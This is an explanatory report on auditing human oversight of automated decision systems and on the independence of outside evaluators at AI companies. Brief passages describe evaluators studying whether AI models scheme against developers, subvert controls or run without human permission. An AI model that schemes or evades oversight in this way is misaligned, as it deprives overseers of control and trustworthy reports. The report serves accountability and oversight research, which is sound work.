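If the software makes 60 recommendations an hour, it makes 240 in the four hours before anyone stops it. A technical test would have measured only the last ten minutes of that delay. The auditor should run at least one drill at a weekend or while the usual manager is on leave. The auditor should also check that staff can handle urgent cases by hand while the system is off. Where a real interruption could hurt someone, as in a hospital, the drill should use a copy of the system.

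Nobody loses anything by stopping a system in a drill. The person who decides has not promised the minister any savings, and everyone knows the system will be running again by the afternoon. A failed drill is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a successful drill is of its absence. To learn whether people use their power to stop a system when it matters, the auditor has to look at real pauses, and at incidents where somebody considered a pause and decided against it.

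### Report, and return to check the remedies

The report should give the criterion and evidence for each finding, and say who will fix the problem and by when. It should also distinguish problems at the agency, such as caseworkers being unable to stop the system, from limits on the audit, such as records the agency would not release. If managers ask for changes to the draft, the auditor can correct factual errors and keep a record of the other requests.

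On the return visit, the auditor repeats the original tests, because a new policy on overrides is little evidence of improvement if an override still takes 20 minutes. The auditor should vary the cases, since staff may have learned the old ones. Small samples also call for caution. If caseworkers caught 12 of 20 planted errors the first time and 15 of 20 the second, the improvement could easily be luck. The EDPS recommends reassessing the oversight arrangements whenever the system itself changes, because an update can make the reviewers' training obsolete.

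### What to measure about overrides

Many organisations can easily report their override rate, which is the share of the AI's outputs that staff replace. An auditor learns much more from the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that staff override, and from precision, which is the share of overrides that were right.

Suppose software handles 10,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 500 of them wrong (the figures are invented). Under one arrangement, staff must write down a reason for each override, as with the Home Office's IPIC, but under the other they don't have to.

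| | Reasons required | No reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 200 | 900 |
| Override rate | 2% | 9% |
| AI errors overridden | 120 | 300 |
| Catch rate | 24% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 33% |
| AI errors missed | 380 | 200 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 80 | 600 |
| Final errors | 460 | 800 |

Whether written reasons help depends on how much harm each kind of error does. With them, staff leave 460 cases wrong. Without them, staff leave 800 wrong, which is more than the 500 the software would have got wrong by itself. At the welfare agency, though, a missed AI error might leave a family without money for food, while a wrong override might mean paying someone for an extra month. If a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as a wrong override, the total harm is 380 × 10 + 80 = 3,880 with written reasons and 200 × 10 + 600 = 2,600 without them. With no human review at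 all, it would be 5,000.

The second arrangement is better whenever a missed AI error does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a wrong override. Logs don't record how the two harms compare, so somebody has to judge how bad each mistake is for the people it affects. The auditor should ask who in the organisation made that judgement and when.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether human review is working. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, reviewers may approve most outputs unchanged because the model is good or because the review is only ceremonial. A high rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS regards a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly as badly designed, and would keep it out of use until it was fixed.

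In its draft, the Dutch authority calls the override rate a starting point for further investigation. The final guidance also lists it among the figures to monitor, according to *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). Herrmann (2025), in *Keeping the organization in the loop*, proposes something closer to measuring precision, with organisations evaluating whether the interventions were reasonable and whether the people entitled to veto an output have the skill to do so.

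### Seeded errors and review times

To calculate a catch rate, the auditor needs to know which outputs were wrong, but nobody has a complete list of the errors in live work. The auditor can instead seed errors by taking cases with a known answer, changing the software's output to a wrong one, and placing them among the other cases to see whether reviewers notice. The Dutch authority compares this to mystery shopping. The EDPS suggests recording both the accuracy and the speed of the response, and running such tests only where they won't affect individuals or make operators perform worse. At the welfare agency, that means intercepting every seeded case before it reaches the payment system.

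Several details of the design affect the result:

- The test needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones. A caseworker who overrides everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
- The errors should resemble the software's real ones. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight depends partly on how detectable the errors are, and almost anyone will spot a claimant born in 1875.
- There have to be enough of them. If staff catch 6 of 10 seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 30 of 50, the range is about 45% to 74%.
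- They shouldn't be much more common than real errors, because a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes may start looking harder.

Both regulators also suggest having staff decide some cases without the software. If caseworkers do well on these but accept wrong recommendations on similar cases, they have the expertise, but something about the recommendation is stopping them from using it. If they do badly on both, they may need training more than a better override button.

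Seeded errors only test whether reviewers catch the kinds of mistake the auditor thought of. The testing can also do harm. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question an algorithm openly. If managers use the scores to discipline individuals, staff will have a new reason to avoid decisions they could be blamed for. The auditor can reduce this risk by reporting results for the team as a whole and telling staff in advance that seeded cases will occasionally appear.

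Review times are easier to collect and can show that reviewers aren't reading whole files. If nobody can read a typical file in under four minutes and the median review takes 40 seconds, most reviews aren't complete readings. A longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the case. The time a careful review takes also varies with the decision, so the auditor has to time careful reviews of the same kind of case. It helps to compare times early and late in a shift, and before and after a quota changed.

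### What field studies found about overrides

Three studies measured overrides in real organisations, and each found a different way to establish which decisions were right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues used the technical fault to study screeners' decisions. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool displayed scores that were too low or too high for some of the 11,802 referrals in the study. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60% of calls for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the other calls. The investigations supported the screeners' judgement, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

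Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that the tool labelled for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it labelled by mistake. They overrode the other 43% of mistaken labels, so that was their catch rate for this kind of error if the recalculated labels were right. Below the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that screeners detected overestimates. An auditor should therefore calculate separate catch rates for outputs that are too harsh and too lenient.

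The screeners could still see the original records, including information that the tool had miscounted, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both advantages probably helped, but they couldn't test this in the study. New recruits who have always had a score might do worse, which is a reason to test them separately. The correct score is also only a prediction, so it can be wrong about a child.

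*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports a less encouraging result for bail judges. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. The researchers counted a release as a failure if the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again before the case ended. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who released 83% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 83% with the lowest risk scores. This separates judges who are only more lenient than the algorithm from those who are worse at predicting failures.

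At the judges' own release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random.

The better and worse judges overrode at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor with only the override rates could not have told them apart. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.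 An auditor could check whether an agency's overrides also cluster after an alarming case.

Even with this much data, the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably how good each judge was. A welfare office with a few hundred overrides a year would have far too little data to rank its caseworkers this way.

A retailer could run a cleaner test because the decisions concerned car parts. Its software flagged slow-selling products for removal from the shelves, and its buyers rejected more than half the suggestions. For a year, across more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* that the overrides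 reduced profitability by 5.77%.

For new products, however, the buyers' overrides increased profitability by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for these products, while the buyers could ask suppliers what was selling. The overall figure was negative because most parts were older. If the company had abolished overrides because of that figure, it would have lost the profitable ones. A single precision figure for a welfare agency could mislead in the same way if caseworkers are usually wrong about routine claims but right about people who have just left hospital.

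### When nobody learns the right answer

The retailer's method would be indefensible in many of the places that most need an audit. A child welfare office, for example, should not ignore its screeners at random to see which children come to harm. In such places, the decision also often prevents anyone from seeing what would have happened otherwise. If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether he would have come back to court, and an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

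Angelova and colleagues dealt with this using the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to cases at random, so that different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so the researchers could see how that group behaved when free. They then extended the trend across more and less lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released the whole group. Without this method, they would have had to allow for anything from none to all of the detained defendants misbehaving, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

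Few organisations assign cases this way or have enough of them, but an auditor can get partial answers from other sources. A panel of experienced caseworkers could decide a sample of old cases without seeing the recommendation or the original decision. Their disagreements with the agency would point to possible errors, though a panel can make the same mistakes as the agency. Successful appeals identify some decisions that were certainly wrong, but they provide little information about claimants who never appealed, who may have been the least able to defend themselves. If these sources and the seeded errors all suggest that caseworkers miss the same kind of mistake, the auditor has reasonable grounds for that conclusion. If they conflict, the auditor should report a range for the catch rate or state that it is unknown.

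### Staged compliance

People behave differently when they know an auditor is watching. Managers may relax quotas for the month, choose their most confident staff for interviews or ask for more overrides so that the figures look healthy. Some of this is not meant to deceive, because most people take more care over work they expect someone to check.

Records from before the audit was announced are the best protection against people behaving differently because of it. If the median review took 50 seconds in the three months before the agency heard about the audit and four minutes during it, the auditor should report the earlier figure. The auditor can request these records early and compare them with backups or the supplier's copies. Unannounced visits also help, but the organisation must agree in advance to them and to any access to confidential company material.

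Staging is harder to detect if it has become permanent. A caseworker who knows that managers monitor reading time can leave every file open for four minutes while she does something else. Staff who must meet a minimum override rate can reverse a few harmless recommendations each day. Review times and override rates would look good, but the caseworkers would still miss seeded errors.

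## Can auditors be independent of the organisations they examine?

An auditor can run those tests only if she has access, which usually has to come from the organisation she is examining. If that organisation also chose her and pays her, she has reasons to be lenient, but an auditor with no ties to it may see too little to find anything.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health care, transport and environmental protection, and found that the word "audit" covers very different arrangements. Sometimes a company picks and pays its auditor, decides what the auditor can see and has little duty to act on the results. They warn that such an audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself.

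### Five parts of independence

The parts of auditor independence are selection, payment, access, publication and compulsion. An auditor can be strong on one and weak on another, so each is worth assessing separately.

Who chooses the auditor matters because people shop around. When car owners can choose who tests their emissions, they choose lenient testers and are less likely to return to a station that gave them an unfavourable result. Payment also encourages leniency, especially when the auditor hopes to sell something else. Emissions stations with more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated profits by $1.5 billion.

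Familiarity with an organisation can make an auditor less strict, even when no extra money is involved. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient with suppliers they had inspected before. The evidence for rotating auditors as a remedy is mixed, because an auditor new to an organisation doesn't know where to look.

Every audit system in the comparison gives auditors some way to see confidential information, but an organisation can still control what they find. One study of PwC's factory monitoring found that the accounting firm's audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. Unannounced visits prevent some of this. In nursing homes they gave better information about the quality of care, although announced visits may be better for finding organisational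 problems, presumably because the inspector needs the right people to be present.

Giving auditors good access can be of little use if the audited company controls publication of the results. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product, limited it to one assessment, managed the publicity and made readers sign a nondisclosure agreement before seeing the results.

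The power to compel is the rarest of the five. The Robodebt Royal Commission could compel officials to provide documents and testimony. Outsiders without such powers have sometimes faced legal threats, as when Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Most of this evidence compares auditors who also differed in other ways. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a randomised experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting factories there had to submit a yearly environmental audit to the regulator, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

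The researchers took 473 factories and changed the rules for about half of them, chosen at random, for two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. They reported that 7% of factories were over the limit for particulates, while back-checks found that 59% were. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

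The factories' emissions also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary), and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Under the old rules, an auditor could have a financial reason to lie. Suppose she earns $5,000 a year from a factory and expects to keep it as a client for five years if it passes. An honest failing report puts $25,000 at risk. If a false report has a 5% chance of costing her a $20,000 penalty, the expected cost of lying is $1,000, far less than the income she would be protecting. Once someone else assigns her and pays a flat fee, she gains nothing from a false report, and even a small chance of a back-check gives her a reason to be honest.

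The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed, although Raji, Xu and colleagues describe it as a test of who pays. The benefit might be much smaller if a central fund paid the auditor but the company still chose it.

Two features of the Gujarat audits would also be hard to reproduce at an AI company. First, a second team could check a measurement by putting a probe in the same chimney. At an AI company, a second team could read the same minutes and compare conclusions, but it couldn't easily repeat a frank interview with an engineer. Second, the factories had a regulator that could punish them, whereas an honest report might change little at a company that faces no penalty for an unfavourable one.

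### METR's exercise at four companies

Evaluators get access to AI companies by agreement, not by random assignment, and the terms of these agreements have changed quickly over the past year.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how staff used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually candid about the rules:

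- The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.
- They could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions.
- Any company could leave without the public knowing, until it had approved the use of its information.

Letting companies withdraw silently could distort the whole report. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results withdrew, the public would read about four companies with reasonable results and not know that a third of the original group had problems. METR names four participants, and by design readers can't tell whether any others withdrew.

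METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships influenced how it designed the pilot and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

The exercise covered companies rather than single products, but METR's organisational questions were narrow, dealing with monitoring and internal use. METR used "motive" to mean what the AI agents might try to do, and it didn't examine what the companies rewarded their staff for.

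### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started doing this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It wants outsiders to study the material and publish reasoned conclusions instead.

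Akinai (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms, in the Japanese-language *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic gives six METR employees computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The named exclusions are customer data, legally privileged advice and model architecture, though Anthropic may share architectural details if they matter to an assessment. The six work under an enforceable contract and apart from the rest of METR, so that what they learn doesn't spread.

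Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what evaluators need to answer a narrow question, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR is at the top level, which has the same publication rights as the middle level but much wider access. At the top two levels, Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories agreed beforehand, and it makes the final decision on whether something belongs in one of them. METR can publish its opinion on whether a redaction was justified and state what access it actually had.

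In October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and gave little credit to the company's safeguards. According to Akinai, the review began under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or cut any passage, but the company did neither.

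In November METR published a second critical review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by July.

The same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The report states that this time Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, whereas its October announcement had limited redactions to set categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and list much of what was missing, but readers still have to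 take its main conclusions largely on trust. The report adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

This arrangement comes closer than any other current one to covering the organisation. METR can publish analyses of incidents and of how safety measures work in practice. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with this level of access, each publishing its own view of the company's important decisions. Such an evaluator could probably trace how the company approved a launch. Pay, promotion and culture aren't explicitly excluded, but they aren't listed as subjects either, and a risk assessor's computer account is unlikely to give access to personnel files.

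### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a separate task.

Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. One of the team's reports will cover "training incentives", the behaviours that training rewards in a model. The project does not cover OpenAI's incentives for its own staff.

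METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it also plans another test of the company's monitoring. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the most detailed terms. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining how well the company's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Transluce isn't taking payment, although OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can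 ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, so at least some people with power over the company will see the withheld material.

Transluce itself says this is not comparable to employee-like access, and hopes for a broader agreement in early 2027.

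The rules on talking to staff matter most for an audit of people and organisations. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check to meet a deadline, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. And if the engineer isn't on a list of approved contacts, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Her employer would therefore know about the meeting before she could describe the problem. This resembles the screening of interviews that weakened PwC's factory audits, and it would especially discourage staff from speaking after the dismissals earlier that autumn.

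| Arrangement | What evaluators can examine | Limits on publication | Decisions, incentives and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Internal models; how staff use and monitor AI | Redactions; silent withdrawal | Monitoring practices only |
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | Redactions, but no veto | Decisions, in large part; pay and culture not mentioned |
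| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests, internal use of models, monitoring | Redactions; staff statements need confirmation | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Inner workings of models in training | Main audience is OpenAI's researchers | No |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; monitoring | Redactions | Monitoring practices only |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Some models, tests and safety documents | Redactions; nothing on internal-only models | No |

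### Objections and replies

Critics of OpenAI's programme mostly object to its scope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four evaluators OpenAI chose and points out that the company acted voluntarily, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

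OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and one of its managers said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools. These replies are reasonable for a test of a model, but they would not satisfy an auditor who needed internal messages and unscreened conversations to learn whether staff feel free to object to a launch.

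The objections to METR's role at Anthropic go further. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. He wrote in September, before the company published its terms, and makes four main points:

- METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant in the same position would have to withdraw.
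- METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.
- METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do with its government supervisors.

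Gyges suspects that RAND's money was always meant for METR, but admits that he can't prove it.

His point about revocable access is hard to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside the largest banks, but those examiners are backed by a government, while METR has only a contract. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR's right to publish would let it say so publicly, which might embarrass the company but wouldn't restore the access.

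Staffing is easier to fix. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months, enough to hire many more people. The effect on its independence depends on who gave the money.

METR has twice published disagreements with Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence that social ties haven't compromised its independence. But it admitted in the four-company exercise that its relationships affected its judgement calls, and readers can't see the criticisms it decided to leave out. Friends may also find it easier than strangers to tell each other the truth. Someone could test the effect of these ties by having an evaluator without them review a sample of the same evidence, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

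METR has also described its role more modestly than its critics do. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a statement that predates the embedded arrangements, says METR hasn't intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about risk that an outsider could check. She is probably right about the risk that a model will escape human control, which has no settled measure. She is less obviously right about the organisation, since an auditor could already check a claim that a named person can stop a particular model within an hour.

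Better access would not solve this problem by itself. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that evaluators' results are useful. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Even with access to everything, six people could spend months reading and still not know what counts as a failure unless they had first agreed on criteria.

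It is also unsettled who should pay auditors. Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and doesn't depend on it financially or operationally. Akinai reports that Anthropic would eventually like the money to come from a pooled fund or from government, but neither kind of funding exists yet. For now, Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's fees, but the evidence on cross-selling suggests that a firm might still hesitate to criticise a valuable business partner.

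A pooled fund would bring AI companies closer to the Gujarat design, but random assignment would also require enough competent auditors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and random assignment among so few auditors would keep selecting the same ones.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

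Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had pledged to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The commitments remain voluntary, so a company that missed a deadline would break a public promise but not a law. Unless the coming standards provide otherwise, each company can also choose and pay its auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees and publishes, which is close to how Gujarat's factories hired their auditors. OpenAI already presents its four pilots as part of keeping its promise under the accord, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausible. If the pilots do count, a company can comply without letting anyone examine how it makes decisions.

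The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because the companies must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who signs a contract in December may have to agree to its scope without knowing what the standards will require. If the standards specify who must approve a release and who can stop one, auditors will have something definite to check, so it would be sensible for December's contracts to allow the scope to widen.

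## Have audits of AI systems changed what organisations do?

Suppose an auditor publishes a report showing that caseworkers at a welfare agency stop people's payments without reading their replies. The agency rewrites its policy to require caseworkers to read every reply, they start doing so, and fewer families lose money they are entitled to. The audit has led to a published report, a revised document, a changed practice and a benefit to people, but any of the first three can happen without the next. The agency could rewrite the policy but keep a daily quota that leaves no time to follow it, or caseworkers could read every reply and still make the same decisions.

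People who say an audit worked often mean only that someone published a report or revised a document, since both are easy to find. Finding out whether a practice changed requires a follow-up check. To tell whether people are better off, someone also has to measure the harm before and after the audit and estimate what would have happened without it. Some effects are hard to see at all, because an agency that expects an audit can fix its worst faults beforehand, leaving the auditor to report no problems.

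### Face classifiers after Gender Shades

The best-known evidence that an audit can change a product concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from six African and European countries. The products misclassified many darker-skinned women but almost no lighter-skinned men. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the companies' newer versions for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added products from Amazon and Kairos.

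| Company | In the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three companies named in the first audit made fewer errors by August 2018, which shows that a company could cut its errors sharply in little more than a year. The figures don't show that these companies improved more than the others, because nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and either could have improved a great deal from an even worse start. The gap between named and unnamed companies is also uneven. The photographs included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the difference between IBM and Kairos comes to about 15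 faces.

The audit probably caused some of the improvement. If the technology had simply been improving everywhere, Amazon, with its ample money and engineers, should not still have been misclassifying nearly a third of darker-skinned women. Microsoft also said publicly that it had changed its training data and testing, which is a change in practice as well as a better score. But Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs both times, so a company could have improved more on official portraits of politicians than on other pictures.

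It is harder to say whether anyone was better off. A woman whom the software labels correctly avoids an insult and perhaps a practical problem, but more accurate software is also easier to sell for purposes she might object to. In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both announcements came within three weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, during mass protests, so nobody can say how much the audits published one and two years earlier contributed.

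### New York City's hiring law

Buolamwini and her colleagues chose their own targets and published what they found. New York City tried to make such audits routine. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring and promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

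Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* that Local Law 144 requires the auditor to report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, calculated as in the Barcelona audit. But the law sets no minimum ratio, not even the usual 0.80. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.50 and still be allowed to use the tool under Local Law 144.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. Gerchick and colleagues continued the search for hundreds of hours and by early November 2024 had collected 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants.

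Not all of that software falls under the law, and each employer decides whether its own does. If an employer has posted no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it is breaking the law or has concluded that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers that expect embarrassing figures have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits are probably more flattering than the missing ones would be. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the ratios were above 0.80.

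The published figures can hide a disparity because they leave out applicants who don't state their sex or race, and many don't. Suppose a tool selects 100 of the 200 men who state their sex and 88 of the 200 women who do, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.88. Another 200 applicants, half of them men and half women, don't state their sex, and the tool selects 50 of these men and 20 of these women. When all applicants are counted, the selection rates are 50% for men and 36% for women, and the ratio is 0.72. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often conceal a ratio below 0.80.

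For tools that score candidates, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Few employers interview half of their applicants, so an accurate audit can miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 50, and 35 of them are men, the rates are 7% for men and 3% for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

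It is also hard to tell whether a tool improved from one year to the next. Some employers and auditors overwrote each audit by posting the new one at the same web address, and the city keeps no public collection of these audits. One report disappeared from its website before Gerchick and colleagues could check the figures they had taken from it, so they had to exclude it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right place. Relying on complaints was a poor plan anyway,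 because applicants can complain about a tool only if they know it exists, and most employers had posted no notice.

The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, but so far it has only promised to carry them out. The simplest sign that it has done so would be a rise in the number of employers posting audits.

Local Law 144 has produced few published reports. None of the studies identifies an employer that changed or dropped a tool because of what an audit found. Some employers may have done so without it becoming public, since an employer that saw a bad draft audit could abandon the tool and publish nothing. But the law only requires auditors to examine selection rates and scores. They don't have to check who approved the tool or whether a recruiter who distrusts a score can ignore it, so there is little reason to expect the audits to change either.

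### An audit of AstraZeneca's principles

AstraZeneca published ethical principles for its use of data and AI in 2020, and an outside auditor later examined how well the company was following them. Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi observed the process for 12 months and described it in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). The main difficulties they found were common to large companies. AstraZeneca had to get separate parts of the business to follow the same standards, decide what the audit would cover, and explain the changes to its staff. It also struggled to measure outcomes.

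Showing that an audit improved outcomes is harder than it may seem. Suppose an audit leads a team to add a fairness review to software that suggests which hospitals should take part in a drug trial. To show that patients benefited, someone would have to define fairness for this software, find out how it performed before the review existed, and compare it with similar software that had no review. Few teams collect the earlier data, because nobody has asked for it. When an auditor examines a whole company, no unaudited part remains for comparison. If things improve, the cause could be the audit, a new head of department or the enthusiasm that led the company to invite an auditor.

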